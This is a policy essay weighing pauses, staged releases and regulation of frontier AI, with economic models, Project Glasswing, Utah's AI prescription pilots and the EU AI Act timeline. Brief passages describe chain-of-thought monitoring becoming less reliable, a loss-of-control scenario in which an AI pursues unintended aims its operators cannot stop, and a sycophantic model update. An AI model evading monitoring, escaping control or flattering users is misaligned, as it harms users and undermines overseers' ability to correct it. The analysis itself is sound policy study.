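The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument against a pause on training in 2023. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch how it fails and fix it. Belrose thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, depends on the same cycle. A pause would interrupt that cycle, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than existing ones. As evidence, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to study and, in Belrose's view, produced mostly useless or misleading theories.

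Belrose also expects a pause to end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because chips would keep improving while training was halted. Belrose estimates that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times greater after ten years. Developers could use all the extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and their next models might be far stronger than any that researchers had studied.

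The point about research has some support from OpenAI's chief scientist, who writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally (Pachocki, 2026). For example, better reasoning models let researchers look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But he reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning out.

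Belrose's argument applies less well to restrictions on release. If a government bars a model from the market but allows training, the developer's researchers can still study it, though outside researchers and ordinary users cannot. The size of the jump also depends on how long the pause lasts. By Belrose's estimate, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of at most 1.7 over the one or two years of extra safety work that Amodei has in mind. Amodei also considers current models well worth studying.

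### A head start for defenders

In 2026, OpenAI expanded iterative deployment into a broader principle it calls resilience. Altman argues that no company can ensure a good future alone, so society has to build defences against each new level of AI ability. If models make it easier to create a pathogen, for example, people will need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. If models become better at finding flaws in software, defenders should quickly use them to repair the most important software. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

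This works only if defenders get the tools first. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* argues that they can, because they can let an AI system read their own code directly and can use the newest models while attackers rely on widely available open-weight ones. The lead may not last long. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has written that open-weight models only months behind the frontier in cyber skills are already available, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

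Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, put this idea into practice. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

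By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious, and confirmed about 91% as real but only 62% as serious.

Repairing the flaws was much slower. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. It was still early, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

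By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, 15 more fixes than in early September. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck thinks this looks like a "staggering failure". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the 217 fixes as the whole project's result.

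That number is almost certainly too low. The record appears to cover only the open-source scans, because it began with the same 23,019 findings that Anthropic reported for those scans in May. Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws by then. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the record lists as fixed. Still, the backlog grew much faster than volunteers could clear it.

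Organisations that repair their own code do better than those that wait for a volunteer to do it. In May, Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, built on a model already on general sale. Within three weeks, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This is some of the better evidence for wide access, since each company that gets the tool can fix its own software.

The head start was also brief. Fable 5 went on general release nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, although its safeguards were meant to keep its most dangerous abilities from attackers for longer. The software industry conventionally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone discloses it. Even a finished patch creates some danger until everyone has installed it. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget (*First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*) that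 a patch gives attackers a blueprint for exploiting the flaw, and that he expects the next year or two to be hard work.

Anthropic defended Glasswing, a slow release, with the same defenders-first argument that OpenAI gives for moving fast. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and sharing it with nobody would not have helped defenders. The argument therefore supports early access for some people and a delay for everyone else.

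Somebody then has to decide who counts as a defender. Most of the launch partners were very large companies, and in *Resilience in the age of AI* the OpenAI Foundation expects organisations with less money to find AI much harder to use for defence. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Altman also wants general AI to reach as many people as possible, because he fears that a handful of companies will otherwise hold all the power. Wide access might help a small hospital more than Glasswing would, but it might also do more to help people who want to attack the hospital.

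### The gap between companies and the public

Regular releases also show the public what companies have built. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every four months. If a rule blocks release for two years but allows training, the developer will end up six models ahead of what the public has seen, and legislators will be debating models they have never used.

The evidence that such a gap matters is indirect. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced Glasswing. During that time, most of the organisations that needed to prepare could not have known what the model could do. Seeing a stronger model can also change people's minds about policy. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some Californian bills it had declined to endorse. If that jump persuaded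 an AI developer, it might persuade legislators too.

But a company can close much of the gap without releasing the model. Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview while restricting access to it, and independent evaluators can inspect models that the public cannot use. This may be enough for officials and specialists, but it does not give ordinary people the direct experience that OpenAI considers important.

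Releasing AI can also speed up the progress that the public needs time to absorb. thezvi compares the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun that set off a huge increase in interest in language models and spending on them. The launch showed millions of people what AI could do and also gave competitors a reason to hurry.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

Critics suspect a company that makes money from releasing models would find reasons to release them anyway. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 post was an excuse to release products without properly isolating and testing them. Chaudhry saw it as part of a wider effort to minimise government oversight. OpenAI had admitted in 2022 that safety and profit can conflict. The two often went together, because its customers strongly preferred models that followed instructions better, but OpenAI expected that more powerful systems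 would often need longer testing, which would delay income.

Chaudhry's charge fits OpenAI's more recent statements less well. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models. In September, Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

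OpenAI still uses iterative deployment. Lehane promises that the company will stop deploying any system it cannot make sufficiently safe. For now, though, OpenAI largely decides for itself what counts as sufficiently safe, and it would lose money by stopping.

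## Is it better to wait or to learn by releasing?

Economists have long studied when it is better to delay a decision until more is known. They first worked out the theory for decisions about wild land.

### Option value

Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth 20. Unflooded, the valley is equally likely to be worth 30, perhaps because a rare plant grows there, or nothing. Its average value is 15, so a government that has to decide today should build. But suppose botanists will settle the question next year. A government that waits can build if the valley is worthless, and get 20, or keep the valley if it is valuable, and get 30, for an average of 25. Waiting is therefore worth 5 more than building now, minus whatever is lost by delaying a year. The extra 5 is called the option value.

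*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) sets out this argument. The OECD also credits Claude Henry, who published on it the same year. The argument depends on the flooding being permanent, since a government that could cheaply drain the valley later would lose little by building now.

The value of waiting also depends on information arriving during the wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This is reasonable for a valley, which botanists can study without flooding it. Much of the dispute over AI is about this assumption, because supporters of iterative deployment think people discover many of a model's faults only by using it.

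### Delaying a law and delaying a release

In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses option value to argue against early AI laws. He takes the idea from finance, where a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how this relates to the environmental version of option value. A regulator can likewise act now or hold its authority in reserve until it knows where the problems are. An early law has to be good enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

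Rinehart thinks existing rules would still apply to AI if lawmakers waited to pass new ones. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, and agencies can also use their powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He concedes that companies dislike the uncertainty, but he expects hasty state laws to be worse.

The same reasoning supports delaying a release. A developer can also wait until it knows where the problems are, and releasing a model makes it harder to change course because customers come to depend on it. The choice therefore depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though often slowly, or give it an expiry date from the start, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. The comparison is closer for a hosted model, and a bad law might well stay in force after a bad model has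 been withdrawn.

Rinehart also assumes that regulators already have some authority they could use later. If they have none, waiting doesn't preserve their option to act, since creating that authority may take years. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if someone can then act. His argument is therefore stronger against detailed early rules than against the preparations in *Radical Optionality*.

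### If time reveals the danger

Economists have also built formal models of AI adoption, and their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about learning.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. A disaster does more damage if the technology has become more powerful. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

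A sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes all future damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

Adoption should therefore be gradual. The sectors where the technology could do the least damage switch first, and the rest follow as confidence grows. In the main numerical example, the new technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful, a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause its disaster, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch back. If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The best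 path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

The case for adopting a faster-improving technology more slowly is that its damage also grows faster. Economists value damage that grows forever by dividing the first year's damage by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a 4% discount rate, the total is about 71 times the first year's damage if damage grows 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows 3.8%. The benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with those still to come.

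This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate, so it is a poor guide to how long to wait.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do most harm, while allowing it in the others. This supports restricting some uses of AI more than withholding it altogether.

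In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But they concede that if early use speeds up learning, it may be worth experimenting with the technology in a few sectors.

### If only use reveals it

Gans (2024) replaces that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so a planner who adopts no AI in that period learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

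Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 10 a period, but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 30 a period. In the first period it loses 2 on average, because 40% of 30 is 12. But the planner then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it is harmless and brings another 10, which adds 6 on average, and otherwise the planner gives it up. Adopting AI is therefore worth 4 overall, even though the planner expects to lose in the first period. If b is the benefit, d the damage and μ the probability of harm, and the future counts as much as the present, full adoption is worthwhile when

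(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b > 0

If adoption is permanent, full adoption still reveals the truth, but too late for anyone to act on it. An optimistic planner, who expects AI to do more good than harm, should then hold back somewhat. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt no AI, may still want to adopt a little in order to learn. Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which tests can find the harm without public use. The table shows how learning affects adoption in the first period.

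| | Only use reveals harm | Tests reveal harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Adoption is reversible** | Faster | No change |
| **Adoption is permanent** | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans (2025), the version published in the journal *Economic Policy*, keeps the main conclusion. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

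Gans accepts that pre-release tests work for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they work for AI systems whose effects depend on how people respond. Testers might find that a chatbot makes it harder to assess students, for instance, but miss that it also gives them new ways to learn. OpenAI found out how people would misuse GPT-3 only by letting them use it, but Anthropic discovered in testing that Mythos Preview could attack software. Gans's model therefore seems to suit social harms better than dangerous technical abilities, at least when testers know which abilities to look for.

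### Testing on a few people first

In Gans's model, a release to 5% of users has only a 5% chance of exposing a harmful system. When adoption is reversible, the best choice is therefore always to release to everyone or to nobody. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow a small trial, which they call a beta test, to reveal much more.

Their model also has two periods. A single developer wants to sell an AI system that may harm people who don't use it. The developer expects less harm than the regulator does, but the regulator doesn't know how much less. The regulator should allow full release if the expected benefit to one more user exceeds the expected harm to everyone from that person's use. Otherwise it should order a beta test. The test should be larger if the results could greatly improve the later decision, and smaller if the test itself is likely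 to do harm. After the test, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or makes the developer withdraw it.

The alternative of making developers pay for any harm would not stop a developer from releasing a system it expects to be harmless, because it would also expect to pay nothing. An upfront tax could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to lower their tax. A company also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

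This is a strong argument for staged release with official approval, but it depends on the regulator's judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so an overanxious regulator could follow their procedure exactly and still block a useful system. Their advice has also changed since an earlier version, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that combining tests with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap.

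If nobody can reverse the first release, they see no role for a beta test, and the regulator should allow or forbid the system on the evidence it already has. They treat this case rather crudely, by giving the second period no weight.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real-world beta test, but the comparison is only partly right because Anthropic's main aim was to give defenders a head start. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) find that a regulator that doesn't know how a company learns should set a limit on users and adjust it over time. Gans (2025) finds that taxes set in advance can work well when there is no hidden disagreement between developer and regulator. Lian and Schaab (2026) add competition between countries, which could make a regulator reluctant to delay releases.

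### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully released model brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case full release also does one-time damage of 300. Never releasing the model is worth 0.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 10 − 30 | 10 | −10 |
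| Wait one period and test | 0 | 9.5 − 15 | −5.5 |
| Release to 5%, with power to withdraw | 0.5 − 1.5 | 9.1 − 3 | 5.1 |
| Release to 5%, without power to withdraw | 0.5 − 1.5 | 10 − 30 | −21 |

Releasing to everyone at once earns 20 over the two periods but has an expected cost of 30, which is 10% of 300.

If the company waits, it gives up the first period's benefits while it runs tests that catch half of all dangerous models. There is a 5% chance that this model is dangerous and the tests catch it. In the other 95% of cases the company releases the model, for an expected benefit of 9.5. There is still a 5% chance that the company releases a dangerous model, which adds an expected loss of 15.

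In the staged release, 5% of users get the model first, which brings benefits of 0.5 and expected damage of 1.5. If the model is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the trial reveals the danger and the company withdraws the model. The company therefore has a 91% chance of going on to full release, which adds 9.1 to the expected benefits. The 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the trial misses the danger adds 3 to the expected damage.

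Suppose nobody can withdraw the model, perhaps because its weights are public, and it spreads to everyone in the second period whatever the trial reveals. The trial is then even worse than releasing the model to everyone at once, because the danger is the same but the public also loses most of the first period's benefits and suffers the damage from the trial.

The power to withdraw is therefore worth 26.1, the difference between 5.1 and −21. If it works less than about 80% of the time when the trial exposes a danger, the company would do better never to release the model. The trial also has to expose enough of the dangerous models. If it exposed only 5% of them, as in Gans's model, the staged release would be worth −19.55 even with a perfectly reliable power to withdraw.

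Supporters of waiting can reply that tests might improve. If tests caught 90% of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 6.1 and beat the staged release, because it avoids hurting people in a trial. Supporters of quick release can reply that 300 overstates the damage. If the damage were less than about 122, releasing to everyone at once would be the best policy in the table. So some of the disagreement is about how bad the harm could be.

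So far the damage has grown with the number of users, but some dangers don't require many users. A single attacker among the first 5% of users might use the model to make a pathogen. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot easily stop it, may not require any public users, and the attack on Hugging Face involved none.

If a dangerous model does its full damage of 300 as soon as anyone uses it, the first stage has an expected loss of 30. Withdrawing the model comes too late to prevent that damage, and the second period can add at most 10. Waiting for the original tests still has an expected value of −5.5, so the best choice is not to release the model at all. Waiting becomes the better choice only if tests can catch more than about 69% of dangerous models.

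A staged release would have suited the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because its harm probably grew with the number of users and OpenAI was able to reverse the update. A staged release would be much less suitable for a model that might help one person start an epidemic, even if the provider hosted the model and could switch it off within minutes.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah began a staged release on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health offers acne prescriptions that an AI system writes from facial photographs and a medical history. The state has waived its licensed-prescriber requirement for one year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the AI system sends prescriptions itself and a physician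 reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions is a good case for learning by use. The harm should grow roughly with the number of patients, and it is usually easy to reverse, because the system can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne, and that Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours.

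The state can also withdraw the system. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Utah's Office of AI Policy, explains that the office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and that a company cannot move to the next stage if it misses a benchmark. The office is less willing to test a use of AI if a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is close to the best policy in the economic models.

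Still, 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. An error that affects one patient in 50 has an 87% chance of occurring at least once among 100 patients. For an error that affects one in 1,000, the chance is less than 10% among 100 patients and 39% among 500. Physicians then check a smaller share of prescriptions just as the number of patients grows. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which should have caught some of the rarer errors. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required of human prescribers.

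An earlier Utah pilot shows how such a trial can provide better evidence than a company's own claims. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At its launch, the company claimed that the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The two figures measure different things, and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, but the second figure at least comes from real patients.

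The Doctronic pilot also led to a dispute over whether to stop it. On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Office of AI Policy kept it running but removed two drugs from the list. Before review is loosened, Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total. The board had also complained that nobody consulted it before the pilot began. Nolla met the board before the state approved the acne pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

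## Can regulation keep pace with AI?

Utah could start its prescription pilots quickly, and can end them at any time, because a state law had already given an office the authority to do both. A government without such a law has to pass one first, and AI may have changed a lot by then. Many supporters of quick release conclude that regulation is too slow to help, but whether they are right depends on what causes the delay.

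### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes, a writer on business and technology, stated it as a rule in 2009: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011)).

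Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, added that the law was, if anything, getting slower. His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) blames gridlocked legislatures, rigid agencies and slow courts, which leave some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. The book containing it, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), gives an example from air pollution. The US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically, but the same statute's requirements for meeting the standard made no allowance for updates, so enforcing them unchanged after an update would have been absurd.

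The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now well known, but those changes have become hard to make.

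A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it still could not foresee a technology's harms. A parliament in 1908 that could pass any law in a day would not have known what to require of car makers. If people could foresee every harm but needed ten years to pass a law, they would face only the pacing problem.

AI seems to raise both problems. Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 the company suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was unsure how best to test for this, so detailed rules could easily have missed the main dangers. AI also spreads quickly, which leaves less time to regulate it before people depend on it. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach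 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months.

Collingridge had little faith in anyone's ability to predict the harms of new technologies. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply, rather than the strict control that some people think the dilemma supports. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also wanted society to keep several technical options open and limit its dependence on any one of them. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who cannot predict any harms cannot know how much flexibility to pay for. The objection is weaker for hosted AI models, because their providers can already switch them off. Most of the remaining cost comes from ensuring that customers can manage without the models.

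### The case for soft law

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, concludes from the pacing problem that governments should rely on softer tools and act mainly after a harm appears. He doubts that anyone has a workable plan for controlling technologies in advance, and he expects people to cope without one, as they have before.

Soft law means guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and similar measures that nobody can directly enforce in court. Marchant argues for it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law is quick to write and easy to abandon if it fails, and it can apply across borders. He recalls people insisting, 15 years earlier, that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the US still had no binding law specifically on it when he wrote.

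Some soft law works well. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, which gives them a strong reason to comply. But when Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they did what they promised. Marchant also admits that companies have less reason to follow a guideline that would reduce their profits. Delaying the release of a valuable model would do so, which means soft law is probably weakest where a halt would matter most.

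Thierer's confidence in late correction has some historical support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but that control did catch up. The article counts this as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime, and late correction of AI would have to meet the same condition.

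The article also considers nuclear power and aviation, where regulators could not simply wait for an accident because even a rare one could be disastrous. It finds that both have good safety records, partly because competent organisations run fairly few facilities, or highly standardised ones, and build in precautions. Hosted frontier models resemble nuclear power in that a few companies run them. But the article finds risks harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, as AI's are.

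### How long the EU took

The EU's AI Act is a good case for measuring the delay because official records give the date of almost every step. The table uses dates from the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*, Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. "High-risk" systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

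| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | The Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
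| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, 16 months later than planned |
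| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply, a year later than planned |

Enforcement over general-purpose models made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It began 63 months after the first proposal. The EU spent 39 of those months turning the proposal into law, and the other 24 were a grace period that lawmakers had written into the Act.

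The 2021 proposal covered only AI built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. In December 2022, the Council added a section on systems with many possible uses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. This was six days after ChatGPT launched, so governments had presumably begun work on the section earlier. They noticed the gap fairly early, but negotiators were still arguing over the most capable models in the last weeks before the deal a year later, and enforcement did not begin until 2026.

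The high-risk duties faced a different delay. A company that follows an official European technical standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and most of the others are still unfinished.

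Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer, told TechTarget (*EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*) that the Act defines outcomes broadly, while the standards are supposed to tell companies exactly how to achieve them. The EU therefore had a law before most companies could know what it required. The postponement, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

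AI changed much more over the same period. When the Commission made its proposal, OpenAI was still offering GPT-3 through a waiting list. By the time enforcement began, anyone could use Fable 5. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks a leading model could complete with about 50% reliability had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled nine times in 63 months, growing about 500-fold. This is a crude measure, since it covers mostly software, and a model that handles tasks 500 times longer is not 500 times more dangerous. Still, it shows how little a legislator in 2021 could have learned about later models from the ones available then.

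AI companies also release new models faster than legislators pass minor amendments. Anthropic launched Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, while the EU needed eight months to pass an amendment that mostly changed dates.

### Writing rules, noticing harm and acting

The 63 months are the time it took to write rules and bring them into force. A regulator with rules in place can still be slow to notice harm or to act on it.

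Even the company that runs a model can find it difficult to notice a problem. OpenAI had all the data on GPT-4o and still took about three days to see that something was wrong with its update. Regulators usually know less, and Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that many lack the expertise to inspect a complex model. The risk also changes with how people use the model. A chatbot built to answer customers' questions may be fairly harmless until people start asking it for mental health advice. That change can happen without a new release, so a regulator may miss it.

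Officials need time to gather evidence, hear the company's side and choose a measure the company can carry out. Enforcing an existing law can still be much quicker than writing a new one. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT within months of its launch, using a privacy law it already had. The AI Act did not become enforceable against general-purpose models for another three years.

A standing power to halt AI therefore avoids most of the delay in writing rules. Suppose a government needs 39 months to pass a law, six months to notice a harm and one month to act. It would take 46 months to respond if it started writing the law only after noticing the harm, but seven if it already had the power. Passing the law that grants this power would still take 39 months, but the government could do that before the harm occurs.

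Such a law might also stay useful for longer than detailed rules. Legislators could let an authority suspend any model that poses a serious threat to public safety, without predicting whether the threat will come from cyberattacks or something nobody has thought of. Officials would then need to know enough to judge which models pose such a threat.

A power to halt does little to help officials notice harm sooner. In the example, if they took two years to discover the harm, they would need 25 months to respond even with the power in place. In the case of the model that helped attack hospitals, they would have to find out whether the model really made the attacks possible, whether its predecessor could do the same, and whether blocking a few accounts would be enough. Without expert staff and access to the company's records, they would probably either wait until the damage was obvious or shut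 down a useful model on weak evidence. Winter and Bullock's programme would give officials the information but not the power to halt.

Emborg notes two ways to close the gap between technology and law: speed up the law or slow down the technology. She focuses on the first but thinks policymakers dismiss the second too easily, and she urges them to explore an "emergency brake" on highly capable AI. A halt order slows the technology, at least for one model, and could give legislators time to write better rules. But a suspension of a few weeks would hardly help a legislature that needs three years to write them.

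### Faster ways to regulate

One remedy, which Winter and Bullock also favour, is to let an agency update parts of a law. In the EU, the Commission can do this through "delegated acts", which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In the AI Act negotiations, the Commission proposed a power to change particular uses within existing areas of the high-risk list, but the Parliament wanted to let it add whole new areas. The wider power would allow a quicker response to new dangers, but it would leave more important decisions to unelected officials.

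Delegated acts work well for updating a number that goes out of date, such as the amount of computing power that makes a model "frontier". They would not have fixed the 2021 proposal, because they can change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and a new set of duties for general-purpose models is hardly non-essential.

American agencies also have a fast procedure, "direct final rulemaking", in which an agency publishes a rule and puts it into effect shortly afterwards without the usual round of public comment. But Marchant and colleagues explain that the agency must withdraw the rule if anyone files an objection, and a threshold that decides which companies face regulation would almost certainly draw one. They also discuss laws that expire after a set period, which should force legislators to reconsider them, though legislators often renew them without much thought.

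A second remedy is to regulate how companies behave and leave out technical detail. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), draws this lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Congress passed the Act while phone, cable and broadcast networks were turning digital. Congress told the FCC to stop established companies from using their control of networks to shut out competitors, and did not try to predict the technology. The FCC carried out that instruction through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

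Wheeler wants an expert agency with continuing authority over AI. It would first make essential inputs, such as computing power and access to models, available on fair terms and then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

Wheeler concedes that the telecommunications industry became concentrated again, as much of the old AT&T merged back together, so a law that stays up to date can still fail to achieve its aim. His first step, fair access, could also conflict with safety when a model is dangerous, although he makes an exception for safety and national security. Rules about conduct also eventually need technical detail. If a law requires companies to test their models responsibly, somebody has to decide which tests are good enough. In the EU, that task fell to standards bodies, and the delay moved there from the legislature.

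Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose handing much of this work to private regulators. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these organisations, which writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they comply. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods, and they can pay specialists more than a government can.

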